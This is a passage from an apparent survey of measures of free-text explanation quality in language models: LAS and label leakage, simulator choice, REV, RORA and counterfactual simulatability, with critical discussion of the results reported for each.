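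Hase and colleagues found a different problem with ST-RE. Its explanations tended to leak on items where the simulator could already guess the output from the question, which left little room for improvement. When a simulator can predict *ŷ* from the explanation alone, it will nearly always predict it from the explanation and question together, so LAS₁ is close to the share of these items that it gets wrong from the question alone. In the worked example, that share was 22.2% and LAS₁ was 21.1 points. A model can therefore raise LAS₁ by leaking on hard questions instead of easy ones, without giving better reasons.

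None of this shows that rationalising models are more faithful. Suppose we gave a second model a question and the first model's answer, with no other information about the first model, and asked for the best argument for that answer. The argument might help a simulator a great deal and earn a high LAS, but it could not describe how the first model had reached its answer. MT-RA's explanations may be like this. ST-RA's could at least affect the answer, because the answering model takes them as input, but LAS doesn't measure whether they do. Hase and colleagues say only that the best explanations affect the simulator's accuracy about as much as human ones do.

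Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue in *FRAME* that treating a simulator's score as evidence of faithfulness requires two assumptions. The first is that agreement between an explanation and *ŷ* is informative about the model's reasoning. They object that a bare statement of *ŷ* agrees perfectly with *ŷ* but reveals very little about how the model reached it. The second is that the simulator reasons in much the same way as the model, which is hard to check because there is no agreed way to train a simulator to do this. They conclude that research should move beyond measures of this kind.

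Newer results also cast doubt on any general advantage for explanations written after the answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would answer a second question about a passage. GPT-5-mini always saw the model's answer to the first question. Adding an explanation written after that answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, compared with 18.4 to 24.0 points for step-by-step reasoning written before it.

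This doesn't establish that the step-by-step reasoning was faithful either. Llama's reasoning raised the predictor's score by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer questions about it.

### T5 as a substitute for a person

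LAS uses T5 to represent a human reader, so Hase and colleagues checked how closely T5 agreed with people on 600 items. Three of the researchers had simulated these items themselves, without practising beforehand. For each item, one saw the question, another saw the explanation, and the third saw both. The explanations came from people and from ST-RA on both datasets.

People's judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's. The correlation was only 0.29 for the explanation's effect on individual items. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5 (an effect of 1), only 50 helped people, and 104 made no difference to people's success. Of the 85 explanations that misled T5, 23 misled people.

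People could often predict the answer from the question when T5 could not, and some explanations that confused T5 did not confuse them. Different people saw the question with and without the explanation, so differences between them may account for some of the apparent effects. T5 was better than the researchers at predicting models' outputs but worse at predicting human labels. The average difference in accuracy was 12.83 percentage points.

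These correlations support using T5 as a rough substitute for people when judging leakage, but they give much less support for relying on its result for a single explanation. Crowd workers' ratings also correlated weakly with LAS. Even perfect agreement would only show that the same explanations help both T5 and people, not that those explanations are faithful.

Scores can also change with the choice of simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, a model of similar age, the score for human explanations of SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09 ± 2.69. The explanations and labels had not changed, so the drop came from the simulator. ST-RA still had the highest score, at 4.74, but its interval of ± 9.68 was too wide to conclude much. For that comparison, they also rebuilt the explained model with RoBERTa.

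Chan and colleagues found a related problem with pretrained simulators. They used the model's output *ŷ* itself as the explanation and measured the plain gain. This explanation always reveals *ŷ*, so they argue that it should score about the same whether the model was right or wrong. On e-SNLI, its scores for right and wrong outputs differed by 33 points with a pretrained T5 simulator, much like the one used for LAS, but by less than 2 points with a simulator trained from scratch.

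One likely reason is that a pretrained simulator can already guess many of the correct answers, so the explanation adds less when the model is right. A simulator trained from scratch reduces this problem but is less likely to reason like the pretrained model it simulates.

Results still depend on the simulator, even with current language models. Poché and colleagues found small benefits from explanations with three newer simulators, but the pattern reversed with Llama-3.1-8B. Telling a simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier, instead of just giving it the classification task, generally lowered the scores. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and oversampling the classifier's errors, so that a simulator can't do well just by solving the task.

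### Training a model not to leak

A measure of explanation quality can also serve as a training target. Hase and colleagues set this up as a game between two models that train together. One answers questions and explains its answers, and the other is the simulator. Both benefit when the simulator predicts *ŷ* from the question and explanation, but the explaining model pays a penalty when the simulator can predict *ŷ* from the explanation alone. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, the reward for an explanation is

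*r* = *α* × p(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) − (1 − *α*) × p(*ŷ* | *e*)

Here p is the simulator's probability for *ŷ*, and *α* sets the balance between helpfulness and avoiding leaks. The researchers chose *α* = 0.8. The made-up figures below show what this reward encourages on a three-choice question where the simulator gives *ŷ* a probability of 0.7 from the question alone.

| Explanation | p(*ŷ* &#124; *x*, *e*) | p(*ŷ* &#124; *e*) | Reward |
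|---|---|---|---|
| A reason that works only with the question | 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| A bare statement of the answer | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The ideal explanation gets the highest reward, but stating the answer still earns a higher reward than an irrelevant sentence. A model that can't find a good reason therefore has an incentive to leak the answer. The reward applies only to the explanations, so the model gains nothing by changing its answers to ones the simulator can predict more easily.

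Because an explanation consists of separate words, the simulator's error gives no smooth gradient for adjusting the explaining model. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating the simulator's probabilities as a reward. An alternative method chooses words as usual but treats each choice as a smooth blend of words when calculating the gradient. It penalises leakage in the same way as the reinforcement learning method, but uses the logarithms of the probabilities.

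The gradient version cut the leakage rate of MT-RA's explanations on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21%, and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. Only one of its four changes in LAS across the two designs and two datasets was statistically significant, MT-RE's improvement on SNLI from −15.83 to −10.08. That improvement may be partly due to chance, because the two repeats of ordinary MT-RE training scored −5.55 and −4.66, both better than the model trained with the game. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and MT-RA's LAS on CommonsenseQA fell to −9.15.

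Hase and colleagues also warn that two models trained together may come to communicate in a way that people don't. A penalty that depends on the simulator can only discourage leaks that the simulator detects.

Hase and Potts (2026) return to the idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, with much larger models and a different safeguard. They reward reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The simulator already sees the original answer, so repeating it in the reasoning adds nothing. As a baseline, the simulator makes the same prediction from the original answer without the reasoning.

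With gpt-oss-120b, the training added about 35 points to the detection of cases where a hint had swayed the model, but only about 2 points to the simulator's accuracy on more general changes to the question.

### When nearly every explanation leaks

If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty, and calculating LAS₀ requires dividing by zero. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) pointed out this problem in *Evaluating Explanations*, and Jiang and colleagues later encountered it on StrategyQA, where LAS was undefined for explanations that stated the answer outright.

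Pruthi and colleagues add that LAS would be high if all but one of the explanations leaked trivially, but this depends on the one that doesn't leak. Suppose the simulator gets about 70% of the answers right from the questions alone and all of them right when it also sees the leaking explanations, so that LAS₁ is about 30. The one non-leaking explanation makes LAS₀ equal to −100, 0 or 100, and averaging the two gives a LAS of about −35, 15 or 65. If that explanation has no effect, the LAS of 15 is about what the human explanations of CommonsenseQA scored, even if the other explanations are a thousand bare statements of the answer.

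Real datasets are less extreme, but the non-leaking group can still be small. On SNLI, about 97% of the human explanations leaked, leaving around 300 that did not, and each of those counted about 32 times as much as a leaking explanation. On CommonsenseQA, about 85% leaked, leaving around 140 that each counted about six times as much.

Hase and colleagues can argue that weighting the groups equally is deliberate, since weighting by size would let the leaking explanations decide the result. The confidence intervals also show when a group is too small to give a stable score. This defence is reasonable for large datasets with some variety in their explanations, but it fails when one group is empty. LAS should be reported with its confidence interval and the group sizes.

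### Leakage within the leaking group

Pruthi and colleagues also question how averaging could solve the problem, especially when the leaks are trivial. The worked example supports their objection. If we replace all 900 leaking explanations with bare statements of the answer, the simulator gets all 900 right, so LAS₁ rises from 21.1 to 22.2 and LAS rises from 5.6 to 6.1, even though 90% of the explanations no longer give any reasons.

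In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with generated explanations. Using a version of e-SNLI that replaces the first sentence of each pair with a picture, they trained explanation generators on different parts of the input and compared the resulting LAS scores.

| What the explanation generator received | LAS |
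|---|---|
| Picture, sentence and label | 4.7 |
| Sentence only | −3.5 |
| Picture only | −6.3 |
| Label only | 6.8 |

A generator given only the label has no information about the picture or the sentence it is supposed to connect. It can still learn the writing style that goes with each label, and its explanations got the highest score. Sia and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the difference between 6.8 and 4.7 may be due to chance. But a measure that corrected properly for leakage should have scored these explanations well below those written from the full input.

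They also tested whether LAS could separate cases where the model's answer to a changed sentence matched people's answers from cases where it did not. A score of 0.5 would mean no separation. LAS scored between 0.41 and 0.59 across the four types of change, and none of the results was statistically significant.

Hase and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, though they never treated leakage as a defect in itself. They wanted to stop it from hiding the explanation's other effects. Reporting LAS₀ and LAS₁ separately would do this better than reporting their average, since 5.6 obscures the gap between −10.0 and 21.1. Poché and colleagues recommend a further check, a baseline that only leaks the label. For LAS, one could replace the leaking explanations with bare statements, as above, and see whether the original explanations score any better.

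### Leakage as a matter of degree

An explanation can make an answer slightly more likely or almost certain, but *k* is either 0 or 1. Hase and colleagues chose a yes-or-no indicator because T5's probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often it was right. Most were just above one third, which is chance level for three choices. As a check, the researchers recalibrated the probabilities and sorted the explanations into evenly spaced levels of leakage, using from 2 to 100 levels. LAS typically changed by less than 1 point, and the ranking of the designs almost always stayed the same.

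This answers the complaint that two groups are too few well, but it does less to address mistakes about what counts as a leak, because the finer levels come from the same simulator. If T5 fails to predict the answer from a phrase that gives it away, dividing its probabilities more finely won't reveal the leak. Hase and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis whenever possible, particularly if an explanation's effect does not rise or fall steadily with its leakage.

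### Whether LAS measures a causal effect

The causal diagram treats an explanation's meaning and its leakage as separate causes of the simulator's success. But the same words often both convey the meaning and leak the label, as in "A girl is not a boy", so holding leakage constant also removes part of the effect that LAS is supposed to measure.

Grouping explanations by whether they leak also complicates the estimate of their effect. A drug trial would have the same problem if doctors grouped patients by whether their blood pressure fell after treatment, then estimated the drug's effect on heart attacks within each group. The drug may work partly by lowering blood pressure, and the patients whose pressure fell may have been healthier to begin with. Similarly, leakage is a property of the explanation whose effect we want to know, and explanations that leak may come from different kinds of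 question from those that do not, as ST-RE's did.

Models can be harder to compare because one may leak mostly on easy questions and another mostly on hard ones, so their LAS₁ values describe different sets of questions. Using more leakage levels would not remove this difference. A fairer comparison would use the same questions for both models, matched by how easily the simulator can guess each model's answer without an explanation.

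## Measuring the new information in an explanation

LAS sorts explanations by whether they leak the answer. Later researchers tried to measure what an explanation adds to a bare restatement of the answer, or how useful it remains when the leaking words are ignored. Both approaches start from Rationale Quality, the score Wiegreffe and colleagues used to compare explanation-first and joint models.

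### Rationale Quality

Rationale Quality is the plain accuracy gain with the gold label as the target, and it does not control for label leakage. A T5 model trained on human explanations makes the predictions. It seems to be a reasonable stand-in for a person, since one of the researchers judged 60 explanations from e-SNLI and CoS-E by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5% of them.

An explanation that fits a wrong answer steers the reader away from the gold label, so it lowers the score. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean poor explanations or wrong answers, and they leave separating the two to future work.

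Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If an explanation raises a reader's confidence in the right answer to a yes/no question from 60% to 90%, accuracy doesn't improve, because the reader would have chosen that answer anyway.

### Information that a reader can use

The successors to Rationale Quality instead measure changes in probability, using *V*-information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with the example of intercepted coded messages. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But an analyst without the key can learn nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to *V*, the set of predictors available to the reader. Under this definition,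 decrypting the message creates usable information, which the classical definition does not allow.

The information in an explanation has to be measured relative to a reader who might otherwise get the answer wrong. If a question has one correct answer, a reader with complete background knowledge and unlimited reasoning ability could always find it, so no explanation would tell them anything new about the answer.

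The uncertainty about an answer *Y* that remains after reading some text *B* is

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) = the lowest average of −log *f*(*y* | *b*) that any predictor *f* in *V* can achieve

Here *f*(*y* | *b*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the answer *y*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The uncertainty is 0 when the predictor gives the answer a probability of 1, 0.105 when the probability is 0.9, and 0.693 when it is 0.5.

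Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to cover information beyond a baseline. If *E* is the explanation and *B* the baseline, then

*I*ᵥ(*E* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *E*)

Both terms include *B*, so *E* only has to supply what *B* lacks. Hewitt and colleagues studied what the layers of a language model encode. A layer might record the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". By itself, it would predict parts of speech worse than a list of the words does, because most words are not ambiguous. Combined with the list, it would supply exactly the information the list lacks.

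In theory this quantity is never negative, because *V* must include predictors that ignore the extra text. But researchers estimate it with a neural network trained on one set of explanations, and a misleading explanation from another source can push the estimate below zero.

### REV: comparing an explanation with a restatement

REV (Rationale Evaluation with conditional *V*-information), by Chen and colleagues, scores an explanation only on what it adds to a vacuous baseline explanation, which is just a restatement. For commonsense questions, a T5 model writes this baseline, *b*, by combining the question and the answer into one sentence. For e-SNLI, a template states that the first sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the second, and another model paraphrases the result so that the evaluators don't learn the template.

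The evaluators are two T5 models trained on human explanations and gold labels. One, *g*, receives the explanation and the vacuous sentence, while the other, *g*′, receives only the vacuous sentence. Both have to produce the answer, and the score is

REV = log *g*(*y* | *e*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*)

If the vacuous sentence gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and the explanation raises this to 0.9, the score is log 0.9 − log 0.6, or 0.405 nats. But if the vacuous sentence alone gives a probability of 0.99, no explanation can score above −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so a careful proof would score almost the same as a weak hint.

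The *y* in the formula can also be the model's own answer, right or wrong, and the score is negative when the explanation supports a different answer. One model was asked where there is likely to be more than one desk drawer. It answered "desk" but explained that there was likely to be more than one in an office. This explanation scored −4.75 on REV because it cut the probability of "desk" by more than 99%. It got the top score of 1 on Rationale Quality because it helped the evaluator predict the gold label.

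### How REV ranks explanations of ECQA

Chen and colleagues compared REV with LAS and Rationale Quality on five sources of explanations for the ECQA questions: the human annotators, a T5 given the gold answer, a T5 that answered before explaining, a T5 that explained before answering, and the vacuous sentences. All three measures ranked the human explanations highest. LAS and Rationale Quality also gave high scores to the vacuous sentences, while REV scored them low, as expected from its construction.

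REV ranked the answer-first model above the explanation-first model, and the other two measures did the opposite. Crowd workers who rated explanations for 230 of the questions agreed with REV's ranking of all four sources they saw. They were told to rate how much an explanation added beyond repeating the question and the answer, which is also what REV is meant to measure. The explanation-first model was also at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues made it choose the most likely of the listed answers after it had written its explanation. This improved its accuracy but weakened the link between its answers and its explanations.

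REV scores are also more finely graded than those of LAS and Rationale Quality. Of 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for gold answers, 56% scored exactly zero on LAS and 60% on Rationale Quality. A zero doesn't show whether the explanation was useless or the evaluator could already predict the answer without it. In about 80% of cases, the sign of REV matched people's judgement of whether the explanation supported the answer.

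### What the vacuous sentence leaves to guess

An explanation can add information to a vacuous sentence that already contains the answer, because REV's evaluators receive neither the question nor the choices. Given "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", *g*′ has to predict that the answer is "refrigerator" and not "mushrooms" or "fresh".

The scores on QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another, suggest that this guess is often hard. Human explanations average 1.39 nats. Since *g* cannot assign a probability above 1, the right answer's probability given the vacuous sentences must have averaged 0.25 or less (geometric mean), below the 0.5 of a coin toss.

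An explanation can therefore score well just by showing which part of the sentence is the answer. When the question is where people keep old pictures and the answer is "attic", the explanation "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" adds nothing, yet REV gives it 0.34. When the question is what is likely to happen if you do housework all day and the answer is "get tired", one model's only explanation was that this is likely to happen "if you are getting tired". This scored 1.36, well above the average of 0.79 for human explanations of ECQA. REV reliably gives a low score to the exact sentence it uses as a baseline, but not to other restatements.

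Jiang and colleagues make a related objection. They consider an adjusted REV that also receives the question, because people judge an explanation with the question in front of them. They report a score of 0.436 for an explanation that merely restates the question, but do not make clear whether it comes from the original REV or the adjusted one. The same weakness would affect both. A reader who can compare "What town is known for disco?" with "Rio de Janeiro is known for disco" can see which words are the answer.

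e-SNLI has the opposite problem. Human explanations score only 0.075, and the models' explanations score below 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B". However, their vacuous baseline sentence for one entailment pair is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", which nearly states the label. If most of the baseline sentences are like this, even excellent explanations would have scored close to zero. Reporting *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) next to REV would show how much information an explanation could have added.

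### RORA: making the leaking words useless

Jiang and colleagues use the question, which a human reader would have, as the baseline. The part of an explanation that leaks the label is usually hard to separate from the rest, so their method, RORA (robust free-text rationale evaluation), trains an evaluator to ignore that part and measures how much information the rest adds for a reader who has seen the question.

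Jiang and colleagues first find the leaking words. They train a deliberately weak classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone, on the theory that it cannot follow reasoning and has to rely on shortcuts. An attribution method then measures how much each word contributes to the classifier's predictions, averaged over the whole dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaking.

The second step is to rewrite those words. A T5 model learns to fill in the blanks left by the flagged words, given the question and an answer. It then fills them in once for every possible answer. For a StrategyQA explanation that ends "The answer is True", one version should keep this ending and another should change it to "The answer is False". The gold label stays the same in both versions. If the classifier has flagged a word that doesn't leak the label, the T5 will probably put the same word back,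 because the surrounding text predicts it better than the answer does.

In the third step, an evaluator learns to predict the gold label from the question and the explanation on all the versions together. The sentence about the answer being true or false now goes with the wrong label about half the time, so the evaluator should learn to ignore it. To encourage this, Jiang and colleagues add a penalty from a method called invariant risk minimisation. If *L* is the evaluator's prediction error on one version of the data, they minimise

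total = Σ [ *L* + *λ* × (slope of *L* when the evaluator's outputs are scaled up or down)² ]

where the sum runs over the versions. The slope is zero only if no rescaling of the outputs would improve the fit to that version. An evaluator that still relied on the leaking words would be too confident on one version and not confident enough on another, so it would pay a penalty. The setting *λ* controls how heavy the penalty is.

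A second evaluator learns to predict the answer from the question alone. The score for each original, unedited explanation is then

RORA = log p(*y* | *x*, *e*) − log p(*y* | *x*)

where the first probability comes from the evaluator trained to ignore the leak.

Deleting the leaking words would be simpler, but the gaps can also give away the answer. In "He did ___ ride the horse", the blank almost certainly hides "not". Training on both the originals and blanked copies doesn't work either. Jiang and colleagues show with a small constructed example that an evaluator could read the answer from the leak when it is there and rely on the reasoning when it isn't. This would be the best strategy on both the originals and the copies, so the penalty would not discourage it.

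### Results on StrategyQA

The facts that come with each StrategyQA question are useful but don't state the answer. Jiang and colleagues compared them with three leaking explanations: the facts followed by the answer, a vacuous sentence, and a sentence that only states the answer. The second row of the table uses a larger model, DeBERTa, instead of T5 as the evaluator, and the third row shows RORA without its correction for leakage.

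| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Vacuous | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA, no correction | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Rationale Quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the two full versions of RORA give the desired pattern, with similar scores for the facts with and without the answer and much lower scores for the other two. Without the correction, stating the answer scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 it would score if the evaluator had otherwise been guessing at random between two answers. LAS is undefined in two places because every explanation leaked.

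The comparison is unfavourable to REV, which Chen and colleagues had not tested on yes/no questions. On such questions, a vacuous sentence like "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" nearly determines the answer. Stating the answer outright then adds only 0.147, which must be close to the highest score any explanation could get.

The correction also matters for explanations that nobody designed to leak. One of GPT-4's explanations, for example, ends with "The answer: yes." The correction lowers the score of GPT-4's explanations by 44%, from 0.501 to 0.283, but that of the human-written facts by only 5%, from 0.121 to 0.115.

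With T5 as the evaluator, GPT-4's explanations still score more than twice as high as the human-written facts. This may be because the evaluator has to work out how the facts fit together, and T5 is not good at that. With DeBERTa as the evaluator, the facts score 0.381 and GPT-4's explanations 0.474, so most of the difference between them depends on the evaluator. *V*-information is supposed to depend on the evaluator, but this means we can't say how informative an explanation is without choosing one.

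### Agreement with people

Jiang and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations that four models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions, on a scale from −1 (does not support the answer) to 3 (adds plenty of information).

| Source | People | RORA | REV | LAS | Rationale Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 |
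| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as people do, but so does Rationale Quality, which does not correct for leakage. The models differ so much in strength that ranking them is an easy test. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with human ratings is 0.36, clearly better than REV's 0.05, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. This supports using RORA to compare large sets of explanations, but not to decide whether a particular explanation is good.

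### Results on ECQA

Each ECQA question has its own answer choices, so no small set of words reveals the answer to every question. The table includes the human explanations from CoS-E, which cover the same kind of question.

| Explanations | RORA | REV | LAS | Rationale Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 0.398 | 0.128 | 0.198 | 0.235 |
| ECQA | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| ECQA and answer | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
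| Vacuous | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Answer only | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.506 | 0.432 |

LAS ranks a bare statement of the answer above everything else. RORA and REV both rank the ECQA explanations far above the vacuous sentences, and adding the answer to them raises neither score much.

However, RORA's correction is incomplete. Vacuous sentences still score 0.325, which is most of what the CoS-E explanations score. This is probably both because RORA misses part of the leak when the answer is worked into a sentence and because many CoS-E explanations are little better than restatements, as Sun and colleagues found when they sorted them by hand.

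The score of 1.30 for ECQA may also be too high. ECQA explanations always discuss the correct choice first, and rewriting individual words doesn't change that order. An evaluator could learn to pick whichever choice is discussed first, and neither the rewriting nor the penalty would prevent this.

RORA could also penalise a good explanation, because the classifier in its first step flags any word that predicts the answer across the dataset, even when the word is part of a reason. In e-SNLI, "not" would probably be one of these words, so "A girl is not a boy" would lose credit for the word that makes it a good explanation. Jiang and colleagues did not test RORA on e-SNLI.

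### Settings, evaluators and length

RORA has two main settings, the threshold for flagging words and the weight *λ*. On StrategyQA, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the score for vacuous sentences to about zero. Raising *λ* from 1 to 20 gave the facts similar scores with and without the answer, but values above 100 pushed all the scores towards zero, because the evaluator began to ignore useful content as well. Between these extremes, the ranking of the four models' explanations hardly changed.

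This is reassuring about the ranking, but Jiang and colleagues could easily see which settings worked because they had written the leaks themselves. Anyone who applies RORA to a new dataset will not know which explanations leak, so they should add some that do. If a bare answer or a vacuous sentence scores well above zero, the settings are too weak.

Absolute REV scores depend heavily on the evaluator. The human explanations in ECQA score 0.794 with T5 Large (Chen and colleagues) and 0.284 with the smaller T5 Base (Jiang and colleagues). When Chen and colleagues tried four evaluators, the scores differed but the ranking of the sources did not. They also warn that REV depends on the quality of the human explanations the evaluators are trained on.

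Longer explanations might score higher because they say more. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between average explanation length and *V*-information across seven datasets. But five of the seven have *V*-information within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the other two. These are a set of film reviews with short explanations (−0.222) and a set of maths problems (0.178), which differ in much more than length. The result is a reason to report length alongside the score, but it doesn't show that padding an explanation would raise its score.

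### Recent uses of the same idea

Newer studies still score what a text adds, but they tend to treat leakage more simply. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessi and colleagues (2025) define "implicit" content as a combination of relevance and novelty. They applied three measures of it to explanations for four tasks and found that explanations with more implicit content helped language models more. However, they judged explanation quality by the models' accuracy, which leakage can also raise.

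*RLP* (2025) uses the gain in log-probability as a training reward. The model writes a short piece of reasoning before predicting the next piece of a text. The reward is the log-probability it then gives to what actually comes next, minus the log-probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that does no reasoning. The model cannot copy the answer into its reasoning because it has not seen the answer. It could still earn the reward by guessing correctly and writing down the guess, which is fine if the goal is better prediction but would not make the reasoning a good explanation.

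Two studies measure how much one model's partly finished reasoning helps another model, and check where that reasoning reveals the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the first segment that states the complete correct answer. For competition maths, it searches for the number. For other tasks, it uses a language model to find the segment, with instructions not to solve the problem or piece the answer together from scattered hints. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) recalculates its score after dropping every point at which the second model had already seen the answer.

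These checks are easy to understand and verify by hand, and reasoning models usually state their answers in a few standard ways. In the second study, 46.8% of the matches on maths problems were boxed final answers. But the checks detect only explicit statements, so they would not flag a text that ruled out all the choices but one.

Chess lets researchers remove leaks more thoroughly because moves have a standard notation. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose and explain moves in endgame puzzles, then asked two other models to work out the chosen move from the position and the explanation. The table shows how often their first guess was right on 50 puzzles, each explained in three styles.

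| What the guessing model saw | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| Position and explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the benefit came from naming the move. With the move hidden, the explanations were hardly better than no explanation, and the small differences could be due to chance. Some of the drop, however, came from unreadable replies, which Parfenova counted as wrong. Llama gave a readable move 88% of the time with the full explanation but only 44% once the move was hidden.

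GPT-4.1-mini itself recovered the hidden move from the position and the masked explanation 38% to 40% of the time. It may have been better at using the explanations, but it had also chosen the moves originally and could have chosen many of them again without any explanation. A fair comparison would need its success rate from the position alone.

### Information, truth and faithfulness

These measures can score false statements as informative. Chen and colleagues say that their measure does not check facts, and Jiang and colleagues say the same of theirs. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the question about housework, the model changed its answer to "backache" and explained that someone with backache cannot move in a straight line. This scored 1.33, almost as much as the explanation of the right answer. In another test, they used database sentences that mentioned the answer but had little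 to do with the question. These averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for the human explanations, so REV does penalise irrelevance. But "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as an explanation of where to put a car near your house, against 0.48 for the human explanation.

A high score also doesn't mean that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied REV to the step-by-step reasoning of GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model, on commonsense questions. GPT-3's reasoning scored 0.92 on average and LaMDA's scored 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. The reasoning supported whatever answer the model gave, and right and wrong answers had similar scores within each model.

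The human ratings can't correct for this, because both groups told their raters to ignore mistakes in the explanations. A measure that agreed perfectly with these raters could still give an explanation a higher score for containing invented facts.

REV and RORA, like LAS, cannot test faithfulness, however well they detect leaks, because all they use from the model is its answer and explanation. Two models that answer "air" and give the same explanation will get the same score, even if one worked out what "in play" means and the other chose "air" because it often appears with "frisbee" in its training data.

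## Testing an explanation on inputs it was not written for

A second question can tell apart two models that answer "air" for different reasons but give the same explanation. Suppose both explain that a frisbee is in play from the throw until the catch, and both are then asked "Where is a frisbee that has just landed likely to be?", with the same five choices. The model that used the meaning of "in play" should switch to another answer, such as "park", while the one that relied on a word association will probably choose "air" again. A reader of the explanation would expect both models to switch, and would probably be wrong about the second.

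Counterfactual simulatability turns this idea into a measure. Write *x*′ for the changed question, or counterfactual input, and *ŷ*′ for the model's answer to it. The simulator predicts *ŷ*′ twice. It sees the original question and the model's original answer both times, but the explanation only once:

gain = Acc(*ŷ*′ | *x*, *ŷ*, *x*′, *e*) − Acc(*ŷ*′ | *x*, *ŷ*, *x*′)

An explanation that only restates the answer, such as "A frisbee in play is likely to be in the air", gives the simulator no new information, so it should not improve the score. The measure therefore doesn't need an adjustment for this kind of leak like the one in LAS.

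### Precision and generality

Predicting a model's answers to changed inputs is an older idea, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023; not the group that developed REV) was the first paper to apply it to free-text explanations. In its example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also say penguins can fly. If it then answers "no" for penguins, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

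Similarly, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, is hard to get in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered "no".

Chen and colleagues had a language model write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Annotators then judged whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to each new question, and discarded the questions for which they implied nothing. Two scores describe the questions that remain:

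precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. An explanation is more general when it applies to a wider variety of questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more kinds of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

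Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the yes/no questions in StrategyQA and on choosing the better of two replies to a user. Precision was only about 80% on StrategyQA, and explanations written before the answer were not much more precise than those written after it. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more precise.

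The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have done with the original answer alone. In a more informative check, the researchers made the model justify the answer it had not chosen on questions it normally got right, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This drop shows that the measure can detect an argument for an answer the model would not normally give. Rationalisations of the model's usual answers are harder to detect, because they will often be consistent with its other answers.

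### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues measured accuracy with and without explanations for 18 models, all in use in January 2026. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. In six of these, the model reads a short profile of a person and predicts heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee will leave, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the profile datasets, the changed question is another profile from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.

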